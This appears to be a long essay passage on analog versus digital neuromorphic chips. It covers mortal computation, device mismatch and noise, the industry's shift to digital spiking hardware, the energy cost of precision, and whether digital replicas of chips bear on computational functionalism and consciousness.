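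### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton proposed mortal computation in 2022. If a learning method uses a device's unknown quirks, the settings it learns are useful only on that device. Hinton writes that such a computation "dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024). Ordinary software is immortal in this sense because people can copy it to another machine. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) applies the idea to analog chips in general, on the grounds that learning adapts each network to its own hardware.

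Calibration makes a network less dependent on a particular chip. It translates a desired time constant into the setting each circuit needs, so the same network description can run on different chips. The more of a chip's behaviour the calibration fails to correct, the more "mortal" the chip remains, meaning that its network is tied to that particular hardware.

Weis and colleagues' results give an idea of the size of this remainder. They trained a network in software to recognise handwritten digits, then ran it on BrainScaleS-2.

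| Where the network ran | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Software, full-precision weights | 98.3% |
| Software, weights rounded to 6 bits and a sign | 98.1% |
| Calibrated chip, no further training | 92.1% |
| Calibrated chip, after further training on it | 98.0% |

Accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points in the move to the chip, and training on the chip recovered nearly all of the loss. If the learned weights had been useless there, accuracy would have been close to 10%, no better than guessing.

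The group also removed much of the calibration and trained a smaller network on the chip. Its accuracy recovered to 96.1%, compared with 96.3% with calibration. The weights had presumably adapted to that chip's mismatch, which is closer to Hinton's idea of mortal computation. But the experiment doesn't show how much worse they would perform on a second chip, which is the main test of whether they are mortal in his sense.

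Some results suggest that only part of what a chip learns is specific to it. *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* describes a network based on a bee's brain, run on a calibrated BrainScaleS-2 prototype. Before adapting to the chip, the network could already guide a simulated bee home after an outward flight, missing the nest by 4.9% of the outward distance on average. The network then adapted through 320 generations of small random changes to its weights, with selection of the best, and the error fell to 1.0%.

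Other analog designs seem to depend very little on the individual chip. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) reports that an analog classifier tested on five randomly chosen chips was robust to manufacturing differences. Capacitors usually match much better than small subthreshold transistors, so the choice of component probably matters.

A change in temperature can also make learned settings unsuitable for the chip they were learned on. In Summ and colleagues' experiments, networks trained in simulation performed best near the chip's calibration temperature. Networks trained on the chip performed well at temperatures below the one used for their calibration, but lost accuracy quickly above it.

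Kleiner uses mortal computation to argue that, if computational functionalism is true, consciousness can't be a program. The argument has three main steps:

1. A program consists of basic operations, such as a processor's instructions, so anything that performs the program's computation must be able to perform those operations.
2. Some conscious animals can't be programmed and can't perform any processor's instructions.
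3. If consciousness is a computation, these animals perform it, so it can't be a program.

The first step is doubtful. A simple adding circuit can't run a processor's instructions either, but a program can certainly add. Kleiner could reply that the circuit and the program perform different computations with the same result. A functionalist could then say that consciousness depends on an organisation that brains and programs can share, even if the operations underlying it differ. Kleiner also leaves open whether ordinary programs could realise a mortal computation.

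Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton's term "mortal computation". It could mean an ordinary computation whose details the programmer doesn't know, or one that uses properties of the hardware that go beyond ordinary computation. Calibrated chips fit the first reading better, since engineers can measure much of what makes each chip different.

Noise also counts against the strongest version of the second. In theory, an analog machine with exact values could solve problems that no digital computer can. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, explain that this advantage disappears once the machine has to tolerate arbitrarily small disturbances. Mismatch may contribute in other ways, but it doesn't let a noisy chip solve problems that no program can solve.

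### Variability in cells and on digital chips

Living neurons vary too. Their ion channels open and close at random, synapses sometimes fail to release transmitter, and no two cells are exactly alike. Zendrikov and colleagues point out that analog neurons, like living ones, fire irregularly even when the input is constant.

Variability has different causes in silicon and living neurons. Most of the difference between two silicon neurons is set during manufacturing, while living cells keep replacing their ion channels and adjusting their excitability. Cells also regulate themselves, but someone usually has to calibrate or train an analog chip.

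Some neuroscientists think randomness in the brain is useful. In one theory, a network represents uncertainty by moving randomly between possible interpretations of its input and spending longer on the more likely ones. Kungl and colleagues tested this theory on BrainScaleS, using random spikes from an ordinary computer or the irregular activity of a separate network on the same wafer rather than thermal noise. BrainScaleS-2 has random event generators for this kind of experiment.

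Digital chips can also produce variability. TrueNorth's neuron circuit, for example, generates random numbers. Such numbers are normally pseudo-random, meaning a fixed rule produces them from a starting value, so the same starting value always gives the same sequence. To imitate the 64 microvolts of thermal noise in the worked example, a digital chip with a 1 ms step would add a random number with a spread of about 20 microvolts at each step. The leak keeps the accumulated noise from growing without limit.

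Mismatch is even easier for a digital chip to imitate, because it only has to store slightly different constants for each neuron. *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (2026) simulated mismatch by giving each transistor a random threshold error, with a spread of 10 mV, that stayed fixed throughout training and testing. It separately added fresh noise to every voltage reading. A digital population with varied constants could have the same advantage over identical neurons as Zendrikov's analog population.

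Variability is therefore a poor test of whether a neuron has continuous dynamics. The switched-capacitor neurons described earlier have mismatch and thermal noise, but their voltages change in steps. Conversely, an analog chip's voltages would still change continuously if its devices were perfectly matched, or if it were cooled until its thermal noise was negligible.

Thermal noise affects digital and analog chips differently because they store their state differently. Heat disturbs the transistors in Loihi, a digital chip, but signal restoration protects the stored voltage. In an analog neuron, a disturbance to the membrane voltage fades only as the charge leaks away.

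Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. If the goal is to solve the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, the neuron that fires at 31.5 ms is wrong by 3.8 ms. If the neuron is considered simply as a physical system, there is no error, because its voltage follows the laws that govern that circuit, whether or not they match the designer's equation.

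## Why industry mostly chose digital spiking chips

Davies and colleagues at Intel criticized three decades of analog chips for poor software support, very restricted features, small scale and "often unpredictable operation". They did not mention energy, which was Mead's main argument for analog circuits.

### Repeatable results and automated design

A network on Loihi goes through the same sequence of states every time it runs from the same starting state with the same input. A programmer who finds a wrong spike can run the network again, pause it just before the fault and read the stored voltages. Repeatability also simplifies factory testing, because any difference between a chip's output and the stored answer for a fixed input means a defect. With an analog chip, the tester has to decide how large a difference is acceptable, and chips that pass may still need calibration.

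*A Digital Neurosynaptic Core Using Embedded Crossbar Memory* (Merolla, Arthur and colleagues, 2011) describes a 256-neuron prototype core that IBM designed before TrueNorth. The designers made it fully digital so that it would benefit from shrinking transistors and so that the hardware would correspond one-to-one with software. Steve Furber, who led the design of SpiNNaker, lists much the same advantages in *Digital neuromorphic technology* (2023): access to the most advanced manufacturing and consistent, repeatable behaviour.

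Digital circuits are also cheaper to design. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* (2013) lists chip area, design tools, testing time and programming time among the main commercial costs, and adds that reusing existing designs gets a product to market sooner. Engineers describe digital logic in code, and software turns the code into gates and arranges them on the chip. Analog designers still choose many transistor sizes and draw much of the layout by hand. *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (Yousefzadeh, 2025) points out that a digital block can be reused in many different systems.

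Standard design tools are built for clocked circuits, so they are less useful for clockless ones like Loihi's. Davies told Cutress that Intel's team came from a company that made Ethernet switches and reused the same asynchronous design style for neurons. This unusual background probably influenced Intel's choice.

### Smaller transistors and stubborn capacitors

Davies also said in that interview that neuromorphic computing "really needs Moore's law", more than almost any other computer architecture. The state of every neuron and synapse has to stay on the chip, so the size of a memory cell limits the size of the network. Loihi had about 131,000 neurons on 60 square millimetres, or about 2,200 per square millimetre. Loihi 2 has up to a million on 31 square millimetres, or up to about 32,000 per square millimetre. This matches the density increase of up to 15 times that Intel announced, which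 it credits to better circuit design as well as the new manufacturing process.

Analog circuits gain much less than digital ones from each new process, partly because the supply voltage falls. Kinget (2014), in *The World Is Analog*, recalls that analog circuits once ran on supplies of plus and minus 5 V, whereas the newest transistors could withstand only about 1 V. If a signal's range falls from 5 V to 1 V, thermal noise must also fall to a fifth to keep the same signal-to-noise ratio. This noise is proportional to 1/√C, where C is the capacitance, so the capacitor has to be 25 times larger. The same voltage drop cuts the energy needed to switch a digital gate of a given capacitance by a factor of 25, because switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage.

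In a slow silicon neuron, however, leakage becomes a limit before thermal noise, which is seldom the main limit in any silicon neuron. The smallest leak that Richter and colleagues measured on DYNAP-SE2 was about 0.8 pA. With that leak, shrinking the capacitor would shorten the longest possible time constant, and below about 0.45 pF the neuron could no longer reach the 20 ms of the worked example. Smaller transistors often leak more, which would reduce the longest time constant further.

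Analog neurons also need a new design for every manufacturing process. *Bottom-up and top-down approaches for the design of neuromorphic processing systems* (2021) compares the area of published neuron circuits. It rescales the digital ones to a common 28-nanometre process but leaves the analog ones at their original size, because simply shrinking them would degrade their performance.

*A Biological-Realtime Neuromorphic System in 28 nm CMOS using Low-Leakage Switched Capacitor* (2014) describes an exception, a mixed-signal system whose synapses shrank fully with the manufacturing process. Digital chips also don't always use the latest process. According to a comparison in *BrainFreeze* (2021), a proposal for superconducting neuromorphic hardware, the original SpiNNaker used 130-nanometre technology, not far from the 180 nanometres of the first BrainScaleS.

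Designers can shrink the digital parts of a mixed-signal chip, but the analog parts limit how small the chip can get. Neuron and synapse circuits occupied 23% of a core on the first DYNAP chip, so even if everything else shrank to nothing, the core would be only about four times smaller.

### Neurons that share and neurons that change

According to *Bottom-up and top-down approaches*, digital neuron circuits take up much more area than analog ones because they simulate a neuron's behaviour instead of getting it from the physics of the transistors. TrueNorth's designers overcame this with time-multiplexing, in which one circuit computes many neurons in turn. Yousefzadeh writes that sharing a circuit among more neurons saves area and reduces communication between cores, while sharing it among fewer improves speed and energy efficiency.

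Designers can also let users change a digital neuron's equation after the chip is made, as Intel did with Loihi 2. An analog designer can include circuits for several behaviours and let users switch them on and off, as the Heidelberg group did, but users can't add an equation the designer didn't plan for.

Intel was willing to give up some energy efficiency for this flexibility. Davies told Cutress that the team had not aggressively optimised Loihi 2's energy use. Sparse activity and the chip's architecture had already produced gains of around 1,000 times on some tasks, and Davies thought versatility mattered more at this stage than increasing those gains to 2,000 times.

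### What precision costs

Analog circuits can still use far less energy than digital ones for a single operation, if the operation doesn't have to be very precise. *Analog Versus Digital* (Sarpeshkar, 1998) is the classic analysis. It measures precision by the signal-to-noise ratio S (signal power divided by noise power) and calculates how much electrical power P a circuit needs to reach a given S.

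Analog circuits have two main kinds of noise. White noise, which includes thermal noise, becomes less important as the circuit uses more power. Flicker noise, also called 1/f noise, is a slower fluctuation that extra power doesn't reduce, but it becomes smaller as the transistors' area A increases. For a subthreshold circuit at a fixed speed, the analysis in simplified form gives

1/S = a/P + b/A

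where a and b are constants of the technology and the task. Solving for the power gives

P_analog = a S / (1 − b S/A)

When the area A is large, the power is proportional to S. As S approaches A/b, the power rises without limit, and more precision requires a larger circuit.

A digital circuit becomes more precise by using more bits, so its power grows only with the logarithm of S:

P_digital = L log₂(1 + S)

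Here L is the power needed per unit of information, which again depends on the technology and the task. S corresponds to N = ½ log₂(1 + S) bits. Each extra bit halves the error and so quadruples S. An analog circuit therefore needs about four times the power for every extra bit, while a digital circuit needs a fixed additional amount. For some digital operations, such as multiplication, power grows faster than this, but still far more slowly than in analog circuits.

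Suppose that at 4 bits an analog circuit uses 1 unit of power and a digital circuit uses 100, and that flicker noise is negligible. The last column shows what happens if digital circuits come to need only a tenth of the power.

| Precision | Analog | Digital | Digital, ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 6 bits | 16 | 150 | 15 |
| 8 bits | 257 | 200 | 20 |
| 10 bits | 4,112 | 250 | 25 |

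The curves cross just below 8 bits for the original digital circuits and just below 6 bits for the more efficient ones. The starting values are arbitrary, but the table shows why making digital circuits more efficient narrows the range of precision where analog is better without eliminating it.

In *Analog synthetic biology*, Sarpeshkar (2014) attributes the crossover to how each kind of circuit carries information. An analog wire carries many bits at once, so at high precision it has to be almost free of noise. A digital circuit spreads the bits over many wires, none of which has to be precise.

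That paper applies the analysis to living yeast cells. An analog adder needs two genes at any precision, while a 10-bit digital adder needs 163 logic gates. Analog and digital use the same energy at about 10 bits, or about 7 if the digital signals use a tenth as many molecules. The crossover therefore isn't the same for every chip.

Sarpeshkar's 1998 paper argues that the most efficient computation mixes analog and digital, with information spread over many wires of moderate precision. *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* (2026) redraws the resource curves with the same crossover and illustrates the mixed approach with a counter for 12-bit numbers. A designer could build the counter from twelve one-bit digital units, one extremely precise analog unit, or three four-bit analog units that send each other a pulse when they overflow. A network of analog neurons that communicate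 by spikes resembles the third design.

### What has changed since 1998

Digital operations have become much more efficient, which moves the crossover with analog towards lower precision. But neural networks also need less precision than most computing. Murmann (2020) notes that trained networks tolerate small errors, especially if engineers add noise during training, and can work with four bits or fewer. Analog arithmetic should do best in that range.

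However, arithmetic often accounts for a small part of a chip's energy use. According to Yousefzadeh, moving data is the main use of power in most computing platforms. On the first DYNAP chip, broadcasting a spike within a core took more than eight times as much energy as generating it. Even if the analog neuron had used no energy to generate its spikes, the total for the two steps would have fallen by only about 11%. Sarpeshkar's formulas describe the resources needed for a computation, but a chip also has to store and move the data.

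Furber warns that an older manufacturing process can also cancel the analog advantage. *BrainFreeze* gives the power of the first BrainScaleS as 2.54 milliwatts per neuron. The system ran up to 10,000 times faster than biology, so at top speed it used about 0.25 microjoules per neuron for each second of biological time. TrueNorth ran a million neurons in real time on 70 milliwatts, which is 0.07 microjoules per neuron for each second. The comparison is rough, because the BrainScaleS neuron is more complex and the two systems ran different networks, but it shows how a digital chip made with a newer process could match the efficiency of an older analog one.

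### From Neurogrid to NorthPole

In 2014, analog and digital chips still looked like close competitors. Neurogrid, the Stanford system with shared dendrites, had 65,536 analog neurons on a chip and a million on a board. TrueNorth had a million digital neurons on one chip that year.

In 2019, Kwabena Boahen's group at Stanford published Braindrop, a mixed-signal successor to Neurogrid with 4,096 neurons. Its 28-nanometre process showed that analog designers could use fairly modern technology, but the chip was built more for efficiency than for scale. In a talk that year, Boahen (2019) presented a sensor that would run on 500 microwatts harvested from vibration, leaving 100 microwatts for its neuroprocessor. With so little power available, an energy saving that Intel could ignore might determine whether the device works.

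IBM's success with TrueNorth did not lead to a lasting line of spiking chips. Davies and colleagues found few, if any, published results in which TrueNorth outperformed the best conventional hardware of its time. On one optimisation algorithm, it used about as much power as Loihi but took a million to ten million times longer to converge. They blame its slow speed and restricted features. IBM had already moved away from analog circuits, and with NorthPole, presented in 2023, it dropped spikes too. NorthPole keeps memory close to the processing circuits and runs conventional neural networks with low-precision digital arithmetic.

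Intel kept using spiking designs and built larger systems. Pohoiki Springs combined 768 Loihi chips, for a total of 100 million neurons, and typically drew less than 300 watts. In 2024, Intel announced Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, and installed it at Sandia National Laboratories. Both are still research machines. Davies told Cutress in 2021 that the programme had no defined roadmap to a product. Davies and colleagues also report that conventional feedforward networks gain little, if anything, from running on Loihi.

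SpiNNaker has moved further towards the market. SpiNNcloud, a Dresden company, sells SpiNNaker2 systems, and Sandia also has one. Furber reports that the new chip improves on the first one's density and energy efficiency by more than a factor of ten. In a comparison cited by Yousefzadeh, SpiNNaker2 needed 7.1 microjoules to run a small fully connected network, and the first Loihi needed 372. Two digital chips can differ about fiftyfold on the same task, so we can infer little about a chip's efficiency just from knowing that it is digital.

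### How far digital has displaced analog

Muir and Sheik (2025), in *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies*, write that digital designs are replacing analog and mixed-signal ones in newer devices. They argue that two problems now stand in the way of commercial success: how to program general applications and how to deploy them at scale. Both have worked for SynSense, which started with analog processors and, as Yousefzadeh notes, now also offers digital ones. They know the trade-off first-hand, but they also have a commercial interest in their optimistic forecast for the technology.

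More surprisingly, Tobi Delbruck, who has spent decades working on neuromorphic sensors at ETH Zurich, writes in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back" while digital technology continued to scale. He still sees a use for mixed-signal circuits close to the sensor. The best example is event cameras, whose pixels report changes in brightness as they happen. These cameras descend from Mahowald's silicon retina, and according to Davies and colleagues, at least five companies were commercialising them by 2021. By that count, the analog tradition produced the field's clearest commercial success, though in sensing rather than computing.

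Analog processors haven't disappeared either. Innatera, a Dutch company, describes its system as mixed-signal and argues that such hardware is the only viable option for devices with very tight power limits, such as implants. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but it also has a product. In 2025, the start-up Polyn sent its first analog chip, designed for voice processing, to be manufactured (James, 2025), and I-Connect007 lists an April 2026 announcement of an automotive chip. These chips show that analog neural hardware still attracts investment, but they are weaker evidence that analog spiking neurons do, because an analog signal processor doesn't have to produce spikes.

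Research on mixed-signal circuits also continues. In *Real-time mixed-signal electronic circuits for understanding and implementing neural computation*, Indiveri (2025) still recommends using all the physics of the devices to save energy. *N-Type-only mixed-signal neuromorphic circuit designs*, a 2026 draft, adapts such circuits to flexible electronics. Manufacturers of flexible electronics often can't make good versions of both the n-type and p-type transistors that ordinary chips use, so standard digital design loses some of its advantage there.

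"Displaced" is therefore accurate for large general-purpose spiking processors, where the main programmes are digital, but too strong for sensors and very small devices. It also implies more competition than there has been in such a small market. The market forecaster Yole, quoted in *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* (2026), put worldwide sales of neuromorphic sensing and computing at $28 million in 2024 and expects $822 million by 2029, which would require sales to nearly double every year.

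Going digital hasn't solved the problem of what to run on the chips. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* finds that software, training and a lack of suitable applications hold back Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 more than the hardware does. It says that large installations beside conventional AI processors in data centres are unlikely in the near term, and that small low-power devices and robots are a better fit.

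Companies chose digital chips because they cost less to develop and are easier to control. In the reasons they gave, companies considered whether a neuron's voltage should be a physical quantity or a stored number only where it affected cost, reliability or performance. If capacitors had shrunk as readily as memory cells, more companies might have built analog neurons, and those neurons would have had the same dynamics as the ones in DYNAP and BrainScaleS today. A chip's commercial success is therefore not evidence of whether it instantiates neural dynamics.

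## Bit-exact digital replicas as a test of instantiation

If a program could imitate an analog chip perfectly, it might seem that the chip had nothing special after all. The argument has two premises:

1. A digital program can reproduce everything an analog chip does.
2. If a program can do that, the chip instantiates nothing that the program lacks.

An analog neuron therefore has no dynamics that its digital replica lacks. Engineers can test the first premise, and they have written programs that imitate several neuromorphic chips. The second premise is philosophical and weaker.

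### Exact replicas of digital chips

IBM's engineers wrote a software simulator of TrueNorth before the chip existed. In *Compass*, Preissl, Wong and colleagues (2012) describe this program as having one-to-one equivalence with the chip's functions. They achieved this by avoiding analog neurons and by using pseudo-random number generators with adjustable starting values, so that the chip and the program could draw the same numbers. Both advance in 1 ms ticks, and only spikes pass between cores.

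Compass and TrueNorth have little in common physically. Preissl and colleagues ran Compass on a supercomputer with 262,144 processors to simulate 65 billion neurons, 388 times slower than real time. Compass bundles spikes into messages between processors, which TrueNorth doesn't do, but this doesn't affect which neurons fire at which tick.

Modha wrote in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* that the equivalence held "at the functional level of spikes". The equivalence let the team develop applications and check the chip's logic before the factory delivered any chips. Modha offered a $1,000 bottle of champagne to anyone who could find a bug in the design, but nobody found one.

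A third kind of machine can run the same model. *FPGA Based Emulation Environment for Neuromorphic Architectures* (2020) describes a version of TrueNorth on an FPGA, a chip whose logic circuits users can rewire. When the FPGA multiplied 100 random matrices by random vectors, using a method that takes hundreds of ticks, its results matched those of Compass one-to-one.

A replica is bit-exact only if every stored digit matches the original's at every time step, so matching spikes are not enough. Michaelis and colleagues came close with their software version of Loihi. In a network of 500 neurons, it reproduced every spike, voltage and synaptic input for 100,000 steps. The network was chaotic, so even a tiny error would have grown until it changed the spikes. No error arose, because the program did the same integer arithmetic as the chip, with the same rounding and in the same order.

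There were two exceptions. After a spike, Loihi uses the memory that normally holds the voltage to time the refractory period, while the program keeps the voltage at zero, so the stored digits differ even though the spikes are the same. Learned weights also differed slightly, because Michaelis and colleagues didn't know how Loihi generates the random numbers for its stochastic rounding. Loihi rounds the same way each time it runs the same network, so a programmer who knew the rule could presumably remove this difference too.

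### Matching a chip that doesn't repeat itself

An analog chip doesn't store its membrane voltages as digits, so a digital replica can't be bit-exact. Even the chip's own results vary, as the repeated runs on BrainScaleS-2 showed. A fairer standard is that the replica should differ from the chip no more than the chip's own runs differ from one another.

Ordinary digital numbers are precise enough for this. Thermal noise on a 1 pF capacitor is about 64 microvolts, so a range of 1 V contains about 15,600 intervals the size of the noise. The number of bits needed to tell them apart is

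log₂(1/0.000064) ≈ 14

A 16-bit number divides the same range into steps of 15 microvolts, about a quarter of the noise.

Calculating the voltage takes more precision than storing it, because a program rounds again at every update. For a neuron with a 20 ms time constant, independent rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic would build up to about 14 microvolts with 1 ms steps and 44 microvolts with 0.1 ms steps. Four more bits would reduce the 44-microvolt error to less than 3 microvolts.

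Even if engineers measured the constants of every mismatched circuit on an analog chip, the replica's random numbers wouldn't match the thermal fluctuations in any given run of the chip. At best, the replica would produce a run that the chip could have produced.

### Chaos and finite precision

In a chaotic network, small differences grow exponentially. Suppose they grow at a rate of 10 per second, which multiplies an error by e^(10t) after t seconds. An error of 15 microvolts then reaches 15 mV, a thousand times its original size, after 0.69 seconds. Adding 32 bits to every number makes the initial error about 4.3 billion times smaller, but the extra time this gains is only

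32 ln 2 / 10 ≈ 2.2 seconds

Even that gain requires a chip without noise. A fluctuation of 64 microvolts grows to 15 mV in about 0.55 seconds, so two runs of the same chip would differ by that much before the 16-bit rounding error had grown as large. Extra precision in the program can't prevent this, because the chip's noise differs in every run.

Some biological naturalists argue that digital computers can't reproduce chaos. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, agree that a computer with finite precision can't follow a continuous chaotic system exactly. But they point out that the system's dynamics restrict it to certain patterns, and that a simulation can preserve its statistics over long periods. Tiny errors soon spoil a weather forecast, yet computer models still capture how hurricanes form and how large they get.

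Averages can also be very repeatable on a noisy chip. Kungl and colleagues found that a neuron's average firing rate on the first BrainScaleS system varied by only about 0.1 spikes per second between trials. A replica of a chaotic analog network should therefore match the network's statistics, such as firing rates and correlations, rather than its individual spikes.

### How closely simulators match

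In one of the most careful comparisons of this kind, van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018, *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*) ran the same cortical model on two digital systems. They ran it on SpiNNaker and in NEST, a widely used simulator for conventional computers. The model represents the cortex under one square millimetre of brain surface, with 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses. For reference, they also ran it in a version of NEST that can place spikes between time steps.

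Between spikes, NEST follows the exact solution of the equations, while SpiNNaker treats the synaptic current as constant within each step and uses fixed-point numbers. Van Albada and colleagues compared the distributions of each neuron's firing rate, the irregularity of its spikes, and the correlations between pairs of neurons. With 0.1 ms steps, SpiNNaker was about as accurate as NEST, but it had to run about 20 times slower than real time. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, a later paper on the same model, calls the agreement excellent for both single neurons and the network.

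SpiNNaker's usual 1 ms time step would have been too coarse because synaptic currents in the model decay with a time constant of 0.5 ms. Van Albada and colleagues note that neuroscientists also use short steps to avoid artificial synchrony.

The worked example shows how such synchrony can arise. One neuron starts at 0 mV and an identical one at 0.3 mV. In continuous time they first fire at 27.7 and 27.4 ms, and the second neuron stays 0.3 ms ahead. A program that solves the voltage equation exactly but registers spikes only every 1 ms makes both fire at 28 ms. Both then reset to zero together and, with the same steady input, stay synchronised. With 0.1 ms steps they stay 0.3 ms apart. A replica can therefore compute every voltage between spikes correctly and still distort the network's statistics.

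Conversely, the statistics can match even when the mechanism is wrong. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews simulations of the same cortical model, now a standard benchmark. Replacing all the varied weights from one population of neurons with their average leaves the usual correlation measures unchanged. Theorists can also calculate the averages and correlations of the population's activity from equations that don't represent individual neurons. A good match on these measures is therefore weak evidence that two systems work in the same way.

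These tests are still in use. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) applied them to 15 minutes of simulated activity, with NEST as the reference, and reported that 16-bit weights with stochastic rounding are viable.

There is less evidence about analog chips. In *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms*, Petrovici, Vogginger and colleagues (2014) used a BrainScaleS program called the executable system specification to predict how three networks would behave on the first-generation hardware. The program solves the neuron and synapse equations numerically and follows each spike through the digital network, including delays and losses. It can also log lost spikes, which users can't read from the real system.

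The specification doesn't simulate individual transistors. Petrovici and colleagues represented mismatch and other variation by giving the synaptic weights random errors with a spread of 20%, because test measurements suggested that calibration couldn't reduce the variation below that level. The specification thus imitates a typical BrainScaleS system, not a particular wafer with its own pattern of errors. Petrovici and colleagues compared its results with those of ideal software simulations, so their experiments test ways to cope with imperfect hardware, not how closely the specification matches a real wafer.

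Designers do simulate analog circuits in more detail before manufacture. Grübl and colleagues warn that this often works for testing single components, but a complete neuron circuit is harder to check because errors spread from one part to another and the settings interact. Larger comparisons are also limited because, according to Senk and colleagues, only a reduced version of the cortical model fits on BrainScaleS.

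DYNAP-SE also has a software emulator, which Michaelis and colleagues list among the tools for developing networks without access to a chip. In Haag and colleagues' learning experiment, the chip and the simulation had similar scores, but this is weak evidence that their neurons behaved alike.

The first premise is therefore well established for digital chips. For analog chips, it is plausible if "everything" means statistical behaviour within the noise. There is no known reason in the physics of these circuits why a sufficiently detailed program would fail to reproduce that behaviour, but nobody in these studies compared a large analog network with its replica as carefully as van Albada and colleagues compared SpiNNaker with NEST.

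### Equal behaviour and equal process

The argument depends on what "everything an analog chip does" includes. If it means only the spikes the chip sends out, a good program can reproduce them, but the second premise doesn't follow, because different physical processes can produce the same spikes. If it also includes the physical process, the first premise is false, because the program changes numbers in memory instead of charging a capacitor.

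Exact matching also misclassifies machines. A second DYNAP chip of the same design would fail an exact-match test against the first because of device mismatch and noise, yet if the first chip instantiates continuous neural dynamics, the second surely does too. Compass, by contrast, matches TrueNorth spike for spike while running on a completely different machine. An exact match mainly requires that both systems have discrete states and follow the same rules.

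A program's failure to match an analog chip exactly also isn't evidence that the chip has something extra, because the chip doesn't exactly match its own previous run.

A recording of every spike time from one run of DYNAP-SE2 would match that run more closely than any simulation could, and more closely than the chip itself would on a second run. But when the recording is played back, the recorded spikes don't affect one another. If an engineer changes the input, the chip and a good simulation respond, while the recording continues as before.

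### Replaying activity into the same neurons

In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) used a more elaborate version of this idea to argue against computational functionalism. They simulated a visual system of five neurons with two inputs. Green light activated both inputs and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light activated only one input and made only one neuron fire.

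They recorded each neuron's voltage under green light and played it back into the same neurons with a simulated voltage clamp. This laboratory device measures a neuron's voltage, compares it with a target and injects whatever current is needed to remove the difference. The effect depended on the light during the replay:

| Light during the replay | What the clamp did | What the neurons did |
|---|---|---|
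| None | Supplied all the missing input | All five fired as recorded |
| Red | Supplied the input that red light left out | All five fired as recorded |
| Green | Injected no current | All five fired as recorded |

In the green case, the neurons' activity already matched the recording, so they drove one another exactly as they would have without the clamp. But if the light had changed, the clamp would have forced them to continue the green pattern.

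Functionalists usually define a computation partly by what the system would do with other inputs. Without that condition, as Gidon and colleagues explain, any object that passes through a series of states, even a rock, would count as performing the computation. The clamp leaves only one possible sequence of states. A functionalist who thinks the original computation was conscious must therefore accept that switching on the clamp may change or abolish the experience, even though it injects no current and leaves the activity unchanged.

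Gidon and colleagues find this paradoxical and conclude that computation may not explain consciousness. They suggest that the relevant possibilities may be those built into the brain's physical structure, which nobody can remove without changing the brain.

Their simulation makes the thought experiment easier to follow, but it doesn't add evidence about consciousness. The clamp stayed idle because the program repeated the same calculation with the same input. In living tissue, as Gidon and colleagues acknowledge, the clamp would have to replace each neuron's present noise with the recorded noise. An analog chip would have the same problem, so the clamp would constantly make small corrections.

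A clamp can realistically stay completely idle only in a system that repeats itself exactly, such as Loihi, where a monitoring program could compare every stored voltage with a recording and never have to correct one. In a brain, the clamp would have to make tiny corrections, so it would no longer strictly do nothing. The paradox is therefore clearest for digital machines, but it remains for brains, because it would still be strange if such tiny corrections could end an experience.

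### The functionalist reply

Functionalists can reply that the clamp does change the system, because it changes how the neurons would respond, as switching on the red light would show. Locking a door similarly changes what the people inside can do, even if nobody tries to leave. Gidon and colleagues accept that the system's functional organisation has changed. When they restate the experiment in terms of a Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer, they make the clamp part of the machine's rules.

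It is still strange that a present experience should depend on possibilities that never arise, but functionalists aren't the only ones who have to accept this. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the causal structure of a physical system, which includes what the system would do in other states. According to Gidon and colleagues, the idle clamp would make the neurons much less conscious under this theory.

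With this reply, functionalists have a better standard than matching output. A replica should have the same causal organisation as the original, meaning that its parts should affect one another in corresponding ways for every input it could receive. The recorded list of spikes fails because its entries don't affect one another. The population equations that Senk and colleagues mention also fail, at least at the level of neurons, because they contain no individual neurons. Compass passes at that level, because if a user changes one simulated neuron's threshold, the effects spread through the network as they would on TrueNorth.

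A detailed simulation of an analog chip could also pass, within the limits set by noise, but only at the level of neurons and synapses. On the chip, the leak and the input currents act on the capacitor at the same time, while a processor typically calculates their effects one after another and then stores the result. This difference matters if consciousness depends on the physical process, but not if it depends on the organisation of neurons. Agreement between the two systems' spikes, however close, can't show which of these views is right.

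Klatzmann and Doerig argue that the second position can't be tested. They imagine a digital chip that replaces part of a patient's brain and processes information in the same way. The patient would behave as before and still report being conscious, so no experiment could show that consciousness had been lost. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that the physical process matters for experience, but the difference in process can still be tested. An engineer can measure a changing membrane voltage on BrainScaleS-2 with an oscilloscope, but can only read a stored number from the digital replica.

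## Whether an analog circuit computes, models or merely evolves

An oscilloscope connected to a neuron on BrainScaleS-2 shows a voltage that climbs, jumps and drops back. This trace alone can't show whether the circuit is computing, modeling a nerve cell or just charging and discharging a capacitor, because it is consistent with all three descriptions.

Suppose the circuit is the neuron from the worked example, with its voltages scaled up twentyfold, so that 200 mV on the capacitor corresponds to 10 mV in the model and the circuit fires at 300 mV. The circuit models a cell only if its capacitor voltage stands for that cell's voltage. Philosophers disagree about what it needs in order to compute. It may need the function of turning inputs into outputs by a rule, a voltage that represents something, or someone who uses it to find an answer. The circuit evolves simply by obeying the laws of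 physics, and it "merely" evolves if it neither computes nor models.

### Two meanings of "analog"

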